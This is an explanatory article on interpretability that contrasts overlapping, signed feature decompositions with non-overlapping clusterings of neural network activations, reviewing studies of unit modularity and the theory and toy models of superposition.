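# Overlapping, signed features and non-overlapping clusters as two ways to decompose neural network activations

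## What does it mean to split a layer's activity into features or into clusters?

An artificial neural network processes its input in layers. Each layer consists of units, or neurons, and each unit outputs one number for a given input. The list of these numbers is the layer's activation vector for that input. A language model processes text as a series of tokens (words or pieces of words), and each layer produces a separate activation vector for every token. A layer often has thousands of units, so people can learn very little from the raw list. Researchers in interpretability, the field that tries to explain what networks compute, therefore break activation vectors down into simpler pieces.

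Clustering a layer's activity means sorting items into groups that do not overlap. Splitting it into features means writing each activation vector as a weighted sum of a few fixed vectors, each of which ideally stands for one feature. A feature is a property of the input, such as "this text is in French", that the network is thought to represent, usually as a direction in activation space (the space with one axis per unit). Features can share units, several can be active on the same input, and they can push the same unit in opposite directions. Clusters are more restricted in that each item belongs to only one.

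Experiments can test whether a sum describes a network's activity well. In *From superposition to sparse codes*, Klindt, O'Neill and colleagues (2025) gave an image network a picture of an elephant, a picture of a pink ball and a picture of both together. The sum of the first two activation vectors was close to the third. The same held for photographs of a dog, a cat and the two side by side. Over ten further examples, the match was significantly better than a baseline in activation space (p < 10⁻⁵) but not in pixel space (p ≈ 0.88), so the additivity comes from the network rather than from the images. Ten examples is a small sample, and two separate objects in one picture are probably a favourable case for additivity.

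### The common form

Stack the activation vectors of n inputs on top of each other and the result is the activation matrix X, with one row per input and one column per unit. Methods of both kinds approximate it by a product:

$$X \approx CD$$

The matrix D is the dictionary. Each of its k rows is a vector with one weight for every unit. The matrix C holds the coefficients, which give the strength of each dictionary vector on each input. For a single activation vector x, the formula is x ≈ c₁d₁ + c₂d₂ + … + cₖdₖ. (Many papers put the inputs in columns, which reverses the order of the product, and some methods add a constant vector to the sum.) *Big Learning with Bayesian Methods* (2014) likewise distinguishes a factor's activity on a data point from its influence on each observed dimension. The distinction matters because overlap and negative numbers can occur in either the coefficients or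 the dictionary vectors.

The formula alone does not determine the dictionary. For any invertible k-by-k matrix R, the pair CR and R⁻¹D has the same product as C and D, so infinitely many dictionaries give the same reconstruction. A method singles out a dictionary through the constraints it places on the two factors. In *A Holistic Approach to Unifying Automatic Concept Extraction and Concept Importance Estimation*, Fel, Boutin and colleagues (2023) wrote the main methods for extracting concepts from network activations as one least-squares problem with a different constraint for each method. Rocchi, Fel and Franchi (2025), in *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones*, extended the list and concluded that the methods "only differ in their constraints". The idea is older than its use in interpretability. *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* (2014) gives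 the corresponding formulas for small image patches, and *A Unified Framework for Spherical Matrix Factorization* (2021) remarks that different constraints lead to different names for much the same operation.

| Method | What C may contain | What D may contain | Coefficients in use per input |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principal component analysis (PCA) | any numbers | rows of length 1, at right angles to each other, any sign | usually all k |
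| Non-negative matrix factorisation (NMF) | zero or positive numbers | zero or positive numbers | several |
| k-means clustering | a single 1 in each row, otherwise zeros | any numbers; the best choice is the mean of each cluster | exactly 1 |
| Sparse coding | mostly zeros; either sign, unless a further constraint rules out negatives | rows of limited length, any sign, possibly more rows than units | a few |

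PCA subtracts the mean from the activation vectors, then finds the directions along which they vary most. No other method with k dictionary vectors can reach a lower squared error on the centred data. However, positive and negative terms cancel in the sum, which makes the individual components hard to interpret, according to *Deep Feature Factorization For Concept Discovery* (2018). NMF avoids this cancellation because it only adds non-negative terms. It needs data without negative values, so it suits layers that end in a ReLU (a function that replaces negative values with zero). Semi-NMF, a variant for data of mixed sign, keeps the coefficients non-negative but allows dictionary entries of either sign.

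K-means can be written as a matrix product because each row of C contains a single 1, which picks out one row of D. The squared error of the product is therefore the summed squared distance between each activation vector and the dictionary vector of its cluster. *k-Means Clustering Is Matrix Factorization* (Bauckhage, 2015) proves this identity and shows that, for a fixed assignment, the best dictionary vector is the centroid, the mean of the cluster's members.

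*Non-negative matrix factorization with sparseness constraints* describes sparse coding as a middle ground between codes that use every element at once and codes that use a single element. The dictionary in sparse coding may also be over-complete, meaning that it has more vectors than the data has dimensions. A typical setting in *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* has 256 dictionary vectors for patches of 10 by 10 pixels. Most interpretability researchers now encounter sparse coding through sparse autoencoders, which compute the coefficients with a small trained network.

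PCA has no sign constraint on its coefficients, as Fel and colleagues point out. Rocchi and colleagues include PCA in their list of methods, so they cannot be right that the coefficients are non-negative in all of them.

### How to measure a decomposition

Two numbers recur whenever researchers compare decompositions. L0 is the number of non-zero coefficients for one activation vector, generally averaged over many inputs. Explained variance is the share of the variation in the activation vectors that the reconstruction reproduces:

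$$1 - \frac{\lVert X - CD \rVert^2}{\lVert X - \bar{X} \rVert^2}$$

Here the squared double bars denote the sum of all squared entries, and every row of X̄ is the mean activation vector. A perfect reconstruction scores 1, and one that always returns the mean scores 0. A decomposition with high explained variance can still miss something important. If every picture in a set of dog pictures contains a dog's head, the head adds nothing to the variance, so PCA may miss it, as Fel and colleagues note.

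Reconstruction accuracy trades off against sparsity, the share of coefficients that are zero. Fel and colleagues ran PCA, NMF and k-means on the penultimate layer of three image classifiers, for ten classes of images with 16,000 images each. On ResNet50, the relative reconstruction error was 0.54 for PCA, 0.57 for NMF and 0.66 for k-means, while the share of zero coefficients was 0%, 44% and 95% respectively. Both orderings held for the other two networks. Tighter constraints reduced accuracy, as one would expect, but they also made the results more stable. When they repeated the extraction on different subsets of the images, k-means found nearly the same vectors each time (an instability score of 0.04 to 0.08, where lower is better), NMF was somewhat less consistent (0.14 to 0.17), and PCA was far less consistent (0.38 to 0.43).

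### Two partitions and two kinds of overlap

A partition divides a set so that every item belongs to exactly one group. In *Cluster and Feature Modeling from Combinatorial Stochastic Processes*, Broderick, Jordan and Pitman (2012) give {1,3,4}, {2}, {5,6} as a partition of the numbers 1 to 6. They contrast this with what they call a feature allocation, in which an item may belong to any finite number of groups, including none. In their example {2,3}, {2,4,6}, {3}, {3}, the number 3 is in three groups, while 1 and 5 are in none. They illustrate the idea with photographs, which can show both a dog and a horse, or no animal. A partition is a feature allocation in which every item belongs to exactly one group.

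Clustering a neural network's activations can mean grouping either the columns or the rows of the activation matrix. Grouping the columns partitions the units, so each unit belongs to one group and presumably has one job. Grouping the rows partitions the activation vectors, so each input (or each token) belongs to one group. Although these are very different claims about the network, both are called clustering, and k-means can do either, depending on whether it is given the matrix or its transpose.

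Partitioning the units rules out unit sharing, where one unit takes part in several features. Each column of D in the factorisation then has at most one non-zero entry. Partitioning the activation vectors rules out co-activation, where several features are active on the same input, so each row of C has at most one non-zero entry.

A method can forbid groups from sharing units without forbidding them from being active together, and vice versa. A k-means centroid is an average of whole activation vectors and normally has non-zero values on most units, so the same unit contributes to many clusters. If the units themselves are partitioned into groups, any number of groups can be active at once. All four methods in the table allow groups to share units, and only k-means forbids co-activation. Single units often respond to several unrelated things, which is evidence against partitioning units but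 not against sorting activation vectors into clusters. Evidence against clustering has to come from inputs on which several features are active together, like the picture of the elephant and the ball.

In the extreme case of local coding, each unit stands for one concept. This corresponds to a dictionary in which each vector has a single non-zero weight. In distributed coding, a concept is a pattern across many units. If a layer represents more features than it has units, which is called superposition, some features must share units.

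### Where sign enters

Talk of "negative" or "opposing" features can refer to three different things.

A feature can have negative weights on some units, which appear as negative entries in D. When *Sparse Modeling for Image and Vision Processing* applied sparse coding to colour patches, 26 of the 256 dictionary vectors showed pairs of opponent colours, 10 of them blue against yellow and 16 green against red or purple. The weights for the two colours in such a vector have opposite signs, but the vector can still have a positive coefficient every time it occurs.

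A coefficient can be negative, in which case the method subtracts the dictionary vector. For example, if a single direction in a language model represented how favourable a review is, its coefficient could be +2 for praise and −2 for a complaint. NMF forbids negative coefficients, PCA routinely produces them, and sparse coding allows them unless the user adds a constraint.

Finally, two features can be anti-correlated across inputs, meaning that one tends to be active when the other is not. "This text is in French" and "this text is in English" are anti-correlated even if all their weights and coefficients are positive. This correlation is between two columns of C over many inputs, so it can't be seen in a single activation vector. Membership in two non-overlapping clusters is always anti-correlated. If one cluster contains a share p of the inputs and the other a share q, the covariance between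 membership in the two is −pq. Anti-correlated features need not point in opposite directions in activation space. Features that do are called antipodal.

Allowing negative entries also affects overlap. Two vectors are at right angles when the products of their matching entries sum to zero. If no entry is negative, every product must be zero, so the vectors have no unit in common. If negative entries are allowed, vectors can be at right angles and still share units, as (1,1) and (1,−1) do. Requiring NMF's dictionary vectors to be at right angles to each other therefore produces non-overlapping groups of units, and requiring the same of the columns of C produces non-overlapping groups of inputs. Fel and colleagues mention this connection between NMF and k-means in passing.

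### A worked example

Take a layer with three units and a dictionary of three vectors, d₁ = (1,0,1), d₂ = (0,1,1) and d₃ = (1,−1,0). Suppose that an input produces the activation vector x = (2,1,3). Then

$$x = 2d_1 + d_2$$

is an exact reconstruction. Unfortunately 3d₂ + 2d₃ is exact as well, and if coefficients may be negative, so is 3d₁ − d₃. The reason is that d₁ = d₂ + d₃, so one can always trade a unit of d₁ for one of each of the others. There are infinitely many solutions, of the form (2−t)d₁ + (1+t)d₂ + td₃ for any number t.

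L0 and explained variance do not distinguish the three solutions, since each has two non-zero coefficients, the fewest possible, and each reconstructs the activation exactly. Basis pursuit, a standard rule in sparse coding, picks the exact solution with the smallest sum of absolute coefficients. Here that is 2d₁ + d₂, with a sum of 3, compared with 5 for 3d₂ + 2d₃ and 4 for 3d₁ − d₃. No other value of t gives a sum below 3. The comparison is fair because the three dictionary vectors have the same length. Sparse coding limits the length of the rows of D because a method could otherwise make its coefficients arbitrarily small by lengthening the vectors.

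Basis pursuit gives a definite answer, but that answer may be wrong. If the network had formed x as 3d₂ + 2d₃, the activation vector would be the same, and basis pursuit would still return 2d₁ + d₂.

If d₁, d₂ and d₃ are instead centroids, their squared distances from x are 6, 8 and 14, so clustering assigns x to d₁ and replaces (2,1,3) with (1,0,1). If the centroid can be rescaled for each input, the best multiple is 2.5d₁ = (2.5, 0, 2.5), which reduces the squared error from 6 to 1.5, compared with a squared length of 14 for x. Most of the remaining error is on unit 2, which d₁ does not use. The contribution of d₂ is missing from the description, and more data would not restore it if the centroids stayed fixed. Adding a centroid at (2,1,3) would fix this input, but this approach requires one centroid for each combination of features that occurs.

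Partitioning the units does not keep the features both whole and separate either, because unit 3 has a weight of 1 in both d₁ and d₂. Grouping unit 3 with unit 1 splits d₂, and grouping it with unit 2 splits d₁. Putting all three units in one group keeps every feature whole but no longer separates them.

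## What is found when every unit is put in exactly one group?

Researchers usually partition units by scoring how similar each pair is, treating the scores as a graph, and cutting the graph into groups. Each unit is a node, and each pair's score is the weight of the edge joining the two units. A good cut leaves heavy edges inside the groups and light edges between them.

In *Modular Representation of Layered Neural Networks* (2017), Chihiro Watanabe and colleagues tested an early method of this kind on a problem with a known answer. They trained a network on data from three independent small networks, and their method split the trained network into three independent parts. Networks trained on ordinary data have no known correct partition, so researchers need a score for the partition itself.

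### The modularity score

The usual score is modularity, written Q, which Girvan and Newman introduced in network science. Lange, Rolnick and Kording (2022), in *Clustering units in neural networks*, used it to cluster the units of small image classifiers. They put the pairwise similarities in a matrix, set the diagonal to zero, and divide by the total so that all entries sum to 1. Call the result Ã. A second matrix, P, has one row per unit and one column per cluster, and its entries give each unit's membership in each cluster. Then

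$$Q = \mathrm{Tr}(P^\top \tilde{A} P) - \mathrm{Tr}(P^\top \tilde{A}\mathbf{1}\mathbf{1}^\top \tilde{A} P)$$

where Tr is the sum of the diagonal entries and **1** is a column of ones. With each unit in a single cluster, the first term is the share of all similarity that falls within clusters. On its own it would favour putting every unit in one big cluster. The second term is the share expected by chance, given each unit's total similarity to the others. One big cluster scores 1 − 1 = 0.

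For example, suppose that among four units, units 1 and 2 have a similarity of 1, as do units 3 and 4, and every other pair has a similarity of s. Splitting the units into those two pairs gives Q = 1/(1+2s) − 1/2, which is 0.5 when s is 0 and about 0.33 when s is 0.1. Once s exceeds 0.5, the split has a lower Q than a single cluster of all four units.

Each row of P must sum to 1. In a hard assignment, a unit has a membership of 1 in one cluster and 0 in the rest. A soft assignment allows fractions, so a unit can divide its membership between two clusters but can't belong fully to both. Suppose s is 0 and we add a fifth unit that has a similarity of 1 to each of the other four. Q is 1/9 if we place it with either pair and 1/6 if we place half of it with each. The higher-scoring soft assignment makes the fifth unit only half a member of each group, even though the unit is as similar to the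 members of each pair as they are to each other. Lange and colleagues also found cases where a soft assignment had the highest Q, although their experiments used only hard ones.

Finding the partition with the highest Q is NP-complete, so no known algorithm can do it efficiently for large graphs. Lange and colleagues approximated that partition by splitting the units repeatedly according to the signs of an eigenvector, then moving randomly chosen units between clusters. This search determines the number of clusters, so the researcher doesn't have to choose it.

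### Near-copies, and two answers for the same unit

Lange and colleagues trained 270 networks on MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits. Each network had two hidden layers of 64 units. For regularisation, some networks had a penalty on the size of their weights, and others used dropout, which switches off random units during training. The researchers discarded 21 networks with a test accuracy below 80%, which left 249.

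The study defined similarity between units in two ways. Under the upstream definition, two units are similar if they respond alike to the input, meaning that their activities vary together or that they are sensitive to the same small changes in the image. Under the downstream definition, they are similar if they matter in similar ways to later computation, measured through the last layer or through the second derivative of the training loss. Each of these four measures has a normalised and an unnormalised version, for a total of eight.

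The layers of 64 units rarely had more than six clusters. However, 500 untrained networks had similar numbers of clusters, so the count is weak evidence about what the networks learned. The paper attributes the count to the MNIST images.

Dropout raised Q more than any other regularisation, although it had been expected to lower Q by spreading each function over many units. The number of clusters barely changed, but the units within a cluster became near-copies of each other, perhaps so that one could replace another that was switched off. A high Q can therefore mean that a layer contains many duplicates rather than a division of labour.

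The disagreement between measures is a bigger problem for partitions. The upstream measures mostly gave similar groupings of units, as did the downstream measures, but the groupings from the two families had little in common. Each comparison was within a single layer of the same network, so only the definition of similarity differed. Training reduced this gap only slightly. A unit can thus belong with one set of units based on its inputs and another based on its effects, but a partition can represent only one of these groupings. It is unclear how far this extends beyond MNIST, which may not require distinct modules at all.

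### Clustering the weights

A year earlier, Filan, Casper and colleagues (2021), in *Clusterability in Neural Networks*, had clustered units without using any data. They drew an edge between two units in adjacent layers if a weight connected them, and gave the edge the absolute value of that weight. To judge a partition into clusters X₁ to Xₖ, they used the normalised cut, or n-cut:

$$\text{n-cut} = \sum_{i=1}^{k} \frac{W(X_i, \bar{X}_i)}{\mathrm{vol}(X_i)}$$

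Here W is the total weight of the edges that leave the cluster, and vol is the sum of the edge weights of all its members. Dividing the n-cut by k gives the average share of a cluster's edge weight that crosses its boundary, so a lower n-cut is better.

Finding the lowest n-cut is also computationally hard, so the authors used spectral clustering. This method computes k eigenvectors of a matrix derived from the graph, uses their entries as k coordinates for each unit, and runs k-means on those coordinates. The authors set k to 12.

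Any uneven set of weights produces some clusters. The weights were therefore shuffled within each layer, the shuffled networks were clustered, and their n-cuts were compared with those of the original networks. This was done with 50 shuffles for small networks and 100 for networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of photographs. In the table below, pruning means removing 90% of the weights.

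| Network in Filan and colleagues | n-cut, trained | n-cut, shuffled (mean) | Edge weight leaving a cluster, trained / shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 10.02 | 10.17 | 84% / 85% |
| Same, pruned | 8.88 | 9.18 | 74% / 77% |
| Same, pruned, with dropout | 8.35 | 9.25 | 70% / 77% |
| VGG-16, ImageNet | 7.80 | 8.21 | 65% / 68% |
| ResNet-50, ImageNet | 4.13 | 4.19 | 34% / 35% |

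Every network in the table was more clusterable than at least 98% of its shuffled versions, but the differences are small. In the fully connected networks, most of the edge weight still runs between clusters. In ResNet-50, training accounts for a difference of about half a percentage point.

The result also did not hold in every case. None of the small convolutional networks beat their shuffles after pruning. A mid-sized convolutional network trained on CIFAR-10, a dataset of small colour pictures, reliably beat its shuffles only with both dropout and pruning. With two clusters instead of 12, no fully connected network passed the test.

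Still, the structure that exists seems to come from learning. Networks trained on random images with random labels that they could not learn were, after pruning, no more clusterable than their shuffles. When the set was small enough to memorise and training used no dropout, all ten networks were more clusterable than their shuffles. Initialisation can also encourage clusters. One method tags each unit at random with one of ten labels, then strengthens the initial weights between units with the same label and weakens the others. After training and pruning on MNIST, the n-cut was 5.75 with no loss of accuracy, so about 48% of edge weight left a cluster. This method worked much less well for convolutional networks.

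### Do the clusters do separate jobs?

Strong connections inside a cluster don't show that its units work on a common task. In *Quantifying Local Specialization in Deep Neural Networks*, Hod, Filan and colleagues (2021) tested whether clustered units share a task in several image classifiers. They built graphs from the weights or from squared correlations between the units' activities, clustered them, and divided each cluster by layer. They then compared each of the resulting groups with 19 random groups of the same size from the same layer.

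A group counted as important if switching it off lowered the network's accuracy. It counted as coherent if its units seemed to respond to related things, which was tested by searching for a single synthetic image that activates the whole group. Another test checked whether switching off a group lowered accuracy more for some classes than others.

Every type of network had more highly important groups than chance would produce, but the typical group was less impressive. On a scale where 1 means "as important as a random group", the averages ranged from 1.06 to 1.21 for VGG-16 on ImageNet, but from 0.68 to 0.96 for the CIFAR-10 network. Clustering is therefore better at finding a few interesting groups than at dividing a whole network into meaningful parts. The groups generally did well on the synthetic-image test, but they were not specific to classes. On average, the damage from switching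 one off varied less from class to class than the damage from switching off a random group.

Near-duplicate units could explain part of this, since duplicates are coherent by definition. Hod and colleagues argue that redundancy does not explain all of it. When they retrained the CIFAR-10 network without dropout or a weight penalty, which should leave fewer duplicates, average importance rose to between 0.99 and 1.05. Their check is unusable for coherence, however, because the synthetic-image results they list for the retrained networks are identical to their results for switching groups off, almost certainly because of a copying error. Their highest coherence scores came from clusters of correlated units in a network trained with dropout, where one would expect the most duplicates.

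### What happens to sign

Similarities and weights can be negative, but the n-cut and the standard form of Q require nonnegative edges. Lange and colleagues therefore use an absolute value in all eight of their measures. Filan and colleagues use absolute weights, and Hod and colleagues use absolute weights or squared correlations.

As a result, two units that always do the opposite of each other have a high similarity. If one unit outputs 1 on French text and 0 otherwise, and another does the reverse, their covariance is negative. But its absolute value is as large as if the units were identical, so they are likely to land in the same cluster. This makes sense if a cluster is meant to collect units that carry the same information, but it makes the cluster harder to summarise, because the average of the two outputs is always 0.5.

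In *Interpreting Layered Neural Networks via Hierarchical Modular Representation*, Watanabe (2018) flips signs before clustering so that units with opposite correlations can be grouped together. Each unit gets a vector of its correlations with every input and output of the network, and two units count as having the same role if their vectors are equal or exactly opposite. The algorithm repeatedly picks a unit at random, adds up the cosine similarities between its vector and all the others, and reverses the vector if the sum is negative. Two vectors can't stay exactly opposite under this procedure, because their two sums always add up to −2 and so at least one of them is negative. The method then merges the most similar units step by step into a tree of clusters.

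The average vector of a cluster keeps the signs of its entries, which earlier methods discarded. In a network trained on MNIST, one cluster was positively correlated with the output for "6" and negatively with the output for "7". But once units' vectors are flipped to align them, the average no longer shows which way each unit originally pointed. Hod and colleagues used a similar alignment only when averaging pictures of what a cluster's units respond to, so it did not affect their clusters.

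*Leveraging Dale's Principle as an Inductive Bias in Recurrent Neural Networks* (2026) also keeps the sign of each connection, using a version of Q that takes the excess of positive connections within clusters and subtracts the excess of negative ones. This score favors putting two units with a strong negative connection in different clusters, whereas a score based on absolute values favors putting them together. The same network can therefore have different partitions depending only on how the score treats negative connections.

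### Unit clustering in 2025 and 2026

The studies by Watanabe, Filan, Hod and Lange used networks that are small or old by current standards. Some later work tries to produce modules through training rather than find them afterwards. *Modular connectivity in neural networks emerges from Poisson noise-motivated regularisation* (2025) reports that a penalty modelled on noise in neurons leads to modular connections. *Sparse Competition during Training For the Emergence of Specialized Modules* (2026) divides a layer into fixed blocks in advance and trains the network to use only one block for each input, which rules out both shared units and co-activation of blocks. Such training may not separate the groups fully. *DNN Modularization via Activation-Driven Training* (2024) trains units to serve particular classes and reports that small leftover activations can still affect the others.

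Researchers still use the older tools. *Inducing, Detecting and Characterising Neural Modules* (2025) applies Louvain, a fast algorithm for raising Q, to reinforcement-learning networks, but finds it limited there because neural networks differ from the graphs it was made for. *Emergence of Functionally Differentiated Structures via Mutual Information Minimization* (2025) computes Q twice for recurrent networks, once from their activities and once from their weights, because the two may divide a network differently.

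In the most ambitious recent attempt, *Large-scale Neuron Community Discovery Reveals Neuron-Sparse Behaviors in Language Models*, Shilov, Fel and colleagues (2026) looked for groups of units in Llama-3.1-8B, a language model with 8 billion parameters. For each of about ten million prompts, they estimated how much each unit in the feed-forward layers influenced the predicted next token, again as an absolute value, and kept the top five units in each layer. They connected units that appeared together more often than expected from their individual frequencies, then ran Leiden, a clustering algorithm for graphs.

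They tested the resulting communities on ten million new prompts. A community passed on a prompt if removing it changed the prediction substantially, and if the prediction remained when they kept the community but removed nearly all other feed-forward units in the same layers. They also checked that those layers mattered to the prediction. One community of six units, spread over six layers, makes the model choose a word that starts with a vowel after "an". Removing it lowered or raised the probability of the model's top prediction by 0.42 on average, while removing six random units had almost no effect. When they kept only those six units and four others, out of 86,016 in those layers, the average change was 0.08.

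Thousands of communities passed the test on some prompts, but together they covered only 10.3% of the prompts. A prompt counted as covered if a community accounted for the contribution of at least one layer. With a minimum of twelve layers, coverage fell to 3.3%. The uncovered prompts may involve computations spread over many units, or the method may have missed some communities.

### What a partition offers and what it cannot express

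With a clean partition, one could study each group separately, prune the groups that a task does not need, and edit one function without disturbing the others. The six-unit community is a small example of this, since removing a handful of units switched off a specific grammatical behaviour. This approach wouldn't need a dictionary of learned directions, because the groups are made of the network's own units.

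Putting each unit in only one group causes a problem when two functions need the same unit, as d₁ and d₂ both needed unit 3 in the earlier worked example. A researcher who removes one function by deleting the group that contains the shared unit also damages the other function. Lange and colleagues give a reason to expect such cases. Knowing what an object is helps to locate it in a cluttered scene, and knowing where it is helps to identify it, so even distinct functions may have to share information.

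Shilov and colleagues relaxed the rule that each unit belongs to exactly one group in two ways. They ran the clustering at six levels of detail and pooled the results, so a unit can belong to several communities. They also excluded from the communities 17 units that were among the most influential on more than 20% of prompts, but kept them active whenever they tested whether a community was sufficient. Four of these units are the "others" that stayed active in the test of the "an" community.

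A strict partition also limits the number of groups. A layer of 64 units can have at most 64 groups, and only if each unit is a group by itself. In superposition, a layer has more features than units, so no similarity score or clustering algorithm can give each feature its own group.

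## Why would a network make its features share units?

If d units are divided into non-overlapping clusters, one per feature, they can represent at most d features. The limit is the same for feature directions at right angles to each other, because a d-dimensional space has room for only d of them. The space has room for far more directions if they may overlap slightly. A network in superposition uses overlapping directions to represent more than d features, at the risk of confusing one feature with another. That risk depends mostly on how many features are active at the same time.

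### How many features fit in a layer

Suppose a layer represents m features, each with a direction of length 1 and a value of 1 (on) or 0 (off). The activation vector is the sum of the active features' directions. Taking its dot product with a feature's direction reads that feature back, giving the feature's own value plus the cosines between its direction and those of the other active features. Researchers call the unwanted sum of cosines interference. If at most k features are active and every cosine is smaller in size than μ, the interference stays below kμ in size. A threshold at 0.5 then separates on from off without error if kμ is at most 0.5.

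Random directions have small cosines. Let a coin toss decide whether each entry of each direction is 1/√d or −1/√d. The cosine of two directions is then the average of d random signs, and the chance that its size reaches μ is at most 2exp(−dμ²/2). There are fewer than m²/2 pairs, so the chance that any pair fails is below m²exp(−dμ²/2). A suitable set of directions must exist if this number is 1 or less, which means

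$$d \geq \frac{4 \ln m}{\mu^2}$$

For a million features of which at most 10 are active at once, μ is 0.05 and about 22,100 units are enough, compared with a million for a partition. Interference on a typical input would be about 0.02, far below the worst case. If 20 features can be active at once, μ halves and the number of units needed rises fourfold, to about 88,400. Some overlap is unavoidable because, by the Welch bound, at least one pair of directions has a cosine of size √((m−d)/(d(m−1))) or more, which is about 0.007 in the case with 10 active features.

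Choosing the directions better would not help much. Garg, Kleinberg and Peng (2026) proved in *How Many Features Can a Language Model Store* that any linear readout that works on every input with k of the m features active needs on the order of (k²/log k)·log(m/k) units. Basis pursuit, which is not linear, needs only about k·log(m/k). The linear figure is probably more relevant to networks, because each layer starts by applying a linear function to the previous layer's output.

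Computing new features takes more units than storing existing ones. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) reviews a result by Adler and Shavit on networks that must be able to compute any chosen list of "A and B" features from pairs of inputs. With fixed depth and numerical precision, d units can compute at most on the order of d²/log d such features. This is far fewer than the exponential number a layer can store, but still far more than d.

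### The 2022 toy model

These bounds show that shared directions can work, but not that training finds them. Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022), in *Toy Models of Superposition*, tested this on networks small enough to inspect completely. Since nobody knows the true features of a real network, they made up the features themselves. Each input is a list f of m feature values. A feature is 0 with probability S, its sparsity, and otherwise takes a random value between 0 and 1. The network squeezes the list into d hidden units, with d smaller than m, and then tries to rebuild it:

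$$h = Wf, \qquad f' = \mathrm{ReLU}(W^\top h + b)$$

Column i of W is the direction wᵢ of feature i in the hidden layer, and b is a list of constants, or biases. The network uses the same matrix, transposed, to read the features back. Training minimises the squared error, weighted by an importance Iᵢ for each feature:

$$L = \sum_{f} \sum_{i} I_i\,(f_i - f'_i)^2$$

Without the final ReLU, the network always learns only the d most important features, much as PCA would. Regardless of sparsity, the interference from representing more features outweighs the benefit.

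With the ReLU, the result depends on the sparsity S. Elhage and colleagues trained a network with five hidden units on 20 features of decreasing importance. When every feature was active on every input, the network again learned only the top five. As the features became sparser, it represented more of them by letting their directions overlap. This overlap began with the less important features and included the most important ones only at higher sparsity. A network with 80 features and 20 hidden units behaved the same way.

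To measure sharing, the study assigned each feature a dimensionality:

$$D_i = \frac{\lVert w_i \rVert^2}{\sum_j (\hat{w}_i \cdot w_j)^2}$$

where ŵᵢ is wᵢ scaled to length 1. A feature at right angles to all others has a value of 1, and a feature that the network ignores has a value of 0. *Polysemanticity and Capacity in Neural Networks* (2022) calls the same quantity capacity and proves that the total over all features can't exceed d. Training therefore divides a fixed budget among the features.

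One might expect the shares to shrink smoothly as sparsity rises. In networks with 400 equally important features and 30 hidden units, they instead clustered at a few fractions, each of which corresponds to a geometric arrangement:

| Arrangement of directions | Features | Dimensions used | Share per feature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tetrahedron | 4 | 3 | 3/4 |
| Triangle | 3 | 2 | 2/3 |
| Antipodal pair | 2 | 1 | 1/2 |
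| Pentagon | 5 | 2 | 2/5 |
| Square antiprism (a cube with one face twisted) | 8 | 3 | 3/8 |

A layer can contain many of these arrangements at right angles to each other, so a feature interferes only with the few others in its own arrangement. Antipodal pairs appeared over a wide range of sparsity levels. Elhage and colleagues warn that the regular geometry may be partly a quirk of the toy model.

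Real features are rarely independent, so the study also varied which features occurred together. The network represented features that always occurred together at right angles if it had enough dimensions, and otherwise close together. When it had very few dimensions, it merged them into one direction. Features that never occurred together tended to point in opposite directions.

### Why a ReLU makes negative interference cheap

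In an antipodal pair, two features share one hidden unit with weights of 1 and −1, so h = f₁ − f₂. The network recovers them as ReLU(h) and ReLU(−h). When only one feature is on, its output is 1 and the other's is 0. The readout fails only when both are on, because they cancel and both outputs are 0.

Shi and colleagues calculate the error for two independent features that are each on with probability p. The antipodal pair has an expected squared error of 2p², compared with p for a network that stores one feature and outputs 0 for the other. At p = 0.05, the errors are 0.005 and 0.05. Sharing gives the lower error whenever p is below one half, or below one third if the one-feature network outputs the missing feature's average value instead of 0. Without a ReLU, the best linear readout explains only half the variance of each feature, no matter how rare the features are.

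The sign of the interference matters because the features are never negative. When only one feature is active, interference pushes the readout of each inactive feature above or below 0. The ReLU sets a negative readout to 0, the correct value, but a positive readout remains as an error. A slightly negative bias can also remove small positive interference, but it shrinks the readouts of active features, so the network lengthens their weights to compensate.

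Negative interference is harmless only while one feature is active. In the triangle, any two directions have a cosine of −1/2. A single active feature with value 1 gives readouts of 1, −1/2 and −1/2, which the ReLU turns into the correct values of 1, 0 and 0. If two features are active with value 1, each reads as only 1/2. If all three are, their directions sum to zero, and no readout could distinguish this input from one with no active features.

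When features are sparse, two or more are rarely active at once. With 20 independent features that are each active 1% of the time, exactly one is active on 16.5% of inputs, and two or more are active on only 1.7%. Inputs with one active feature therefore dominate the loss, and arrangements with negative cosines between features have low error on those inputs.

Garg and colleagues found that adding a bias and an activation function to a linear readout barely raises the number of features a layer can hold. This doesn't contradict the toy model, because their bound covers the worst possible input in large systems, while the toy model minimises average error on inputs where few features are active.

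An antipodal pair also lies on a single line, so a method that allows negative coefficients could describe it with one dictionary vector.

### From shared directions to shared units

In the main toy model, the hidden layer has no activation function. Rotating all its directions together would not change the network's behavior, so there is no fixed answer to which features share a particular unit. Elhage and colleagues therefore also trained versions with a ReLU on the hidden units, which ties the computation to individual units. When features were dense, each unit represented one feature. As sparsity increased, more units became polysemantic, meaning they responded to several unrelated features.

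In another version, the network had to output the absolute value of each of 100 features using 40 hidden units. Computing |f| exactly takes two units, because |f| = ReLU(f) + ReLU(−f), so 40 units are enough for only 20 features. When the features were sparse enough, the trained network represented more features than it had units. Many units had a large weight for one primary feature and smaller weights for others.

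Later studies, which Shi and colleagues recount, show that such sharing is not guaranteed. Braun and others (2025) trained 50 ReLU units to compute ReLU(f) for each of 100 features, and the network reached a lower loss than it would have by computing 50 features perfectly and ignoring the rest. Bhagat and others (2026) traced this advantage to the set-up, which mixed a little of each input into the other outputs, and found that the advantage disappeared without the mixing. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim (2026) then trained a network on the unmixed task with squared error, and it dropped half the features.

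Features shared units again when the errors were raised to the fourth power, which penalises large errors more heavily. Each feature then used five to seven of the 50 units, and each unit was shared by 10 to 12 features. In the absolute-value network, squared error had been enough to produce sharing, so whether features share units depends on both the task and the loss.

### The costs of sharing

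Interference can make a network vulnerable to attack, because small changes to many features at once can add up to a large error in one readout, even if ordinary inputs rarely cause this. In the toy model, vulnerability to these attacks more than tripled as superposition formed. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) used 100 features and 20 units and found both that superposition increased vulnerability and that training for robustness reduced superposition. The evidence from larger networks is mixed. Shi and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bereska and others in which training against attacks sometimes increased the estimated number of features.

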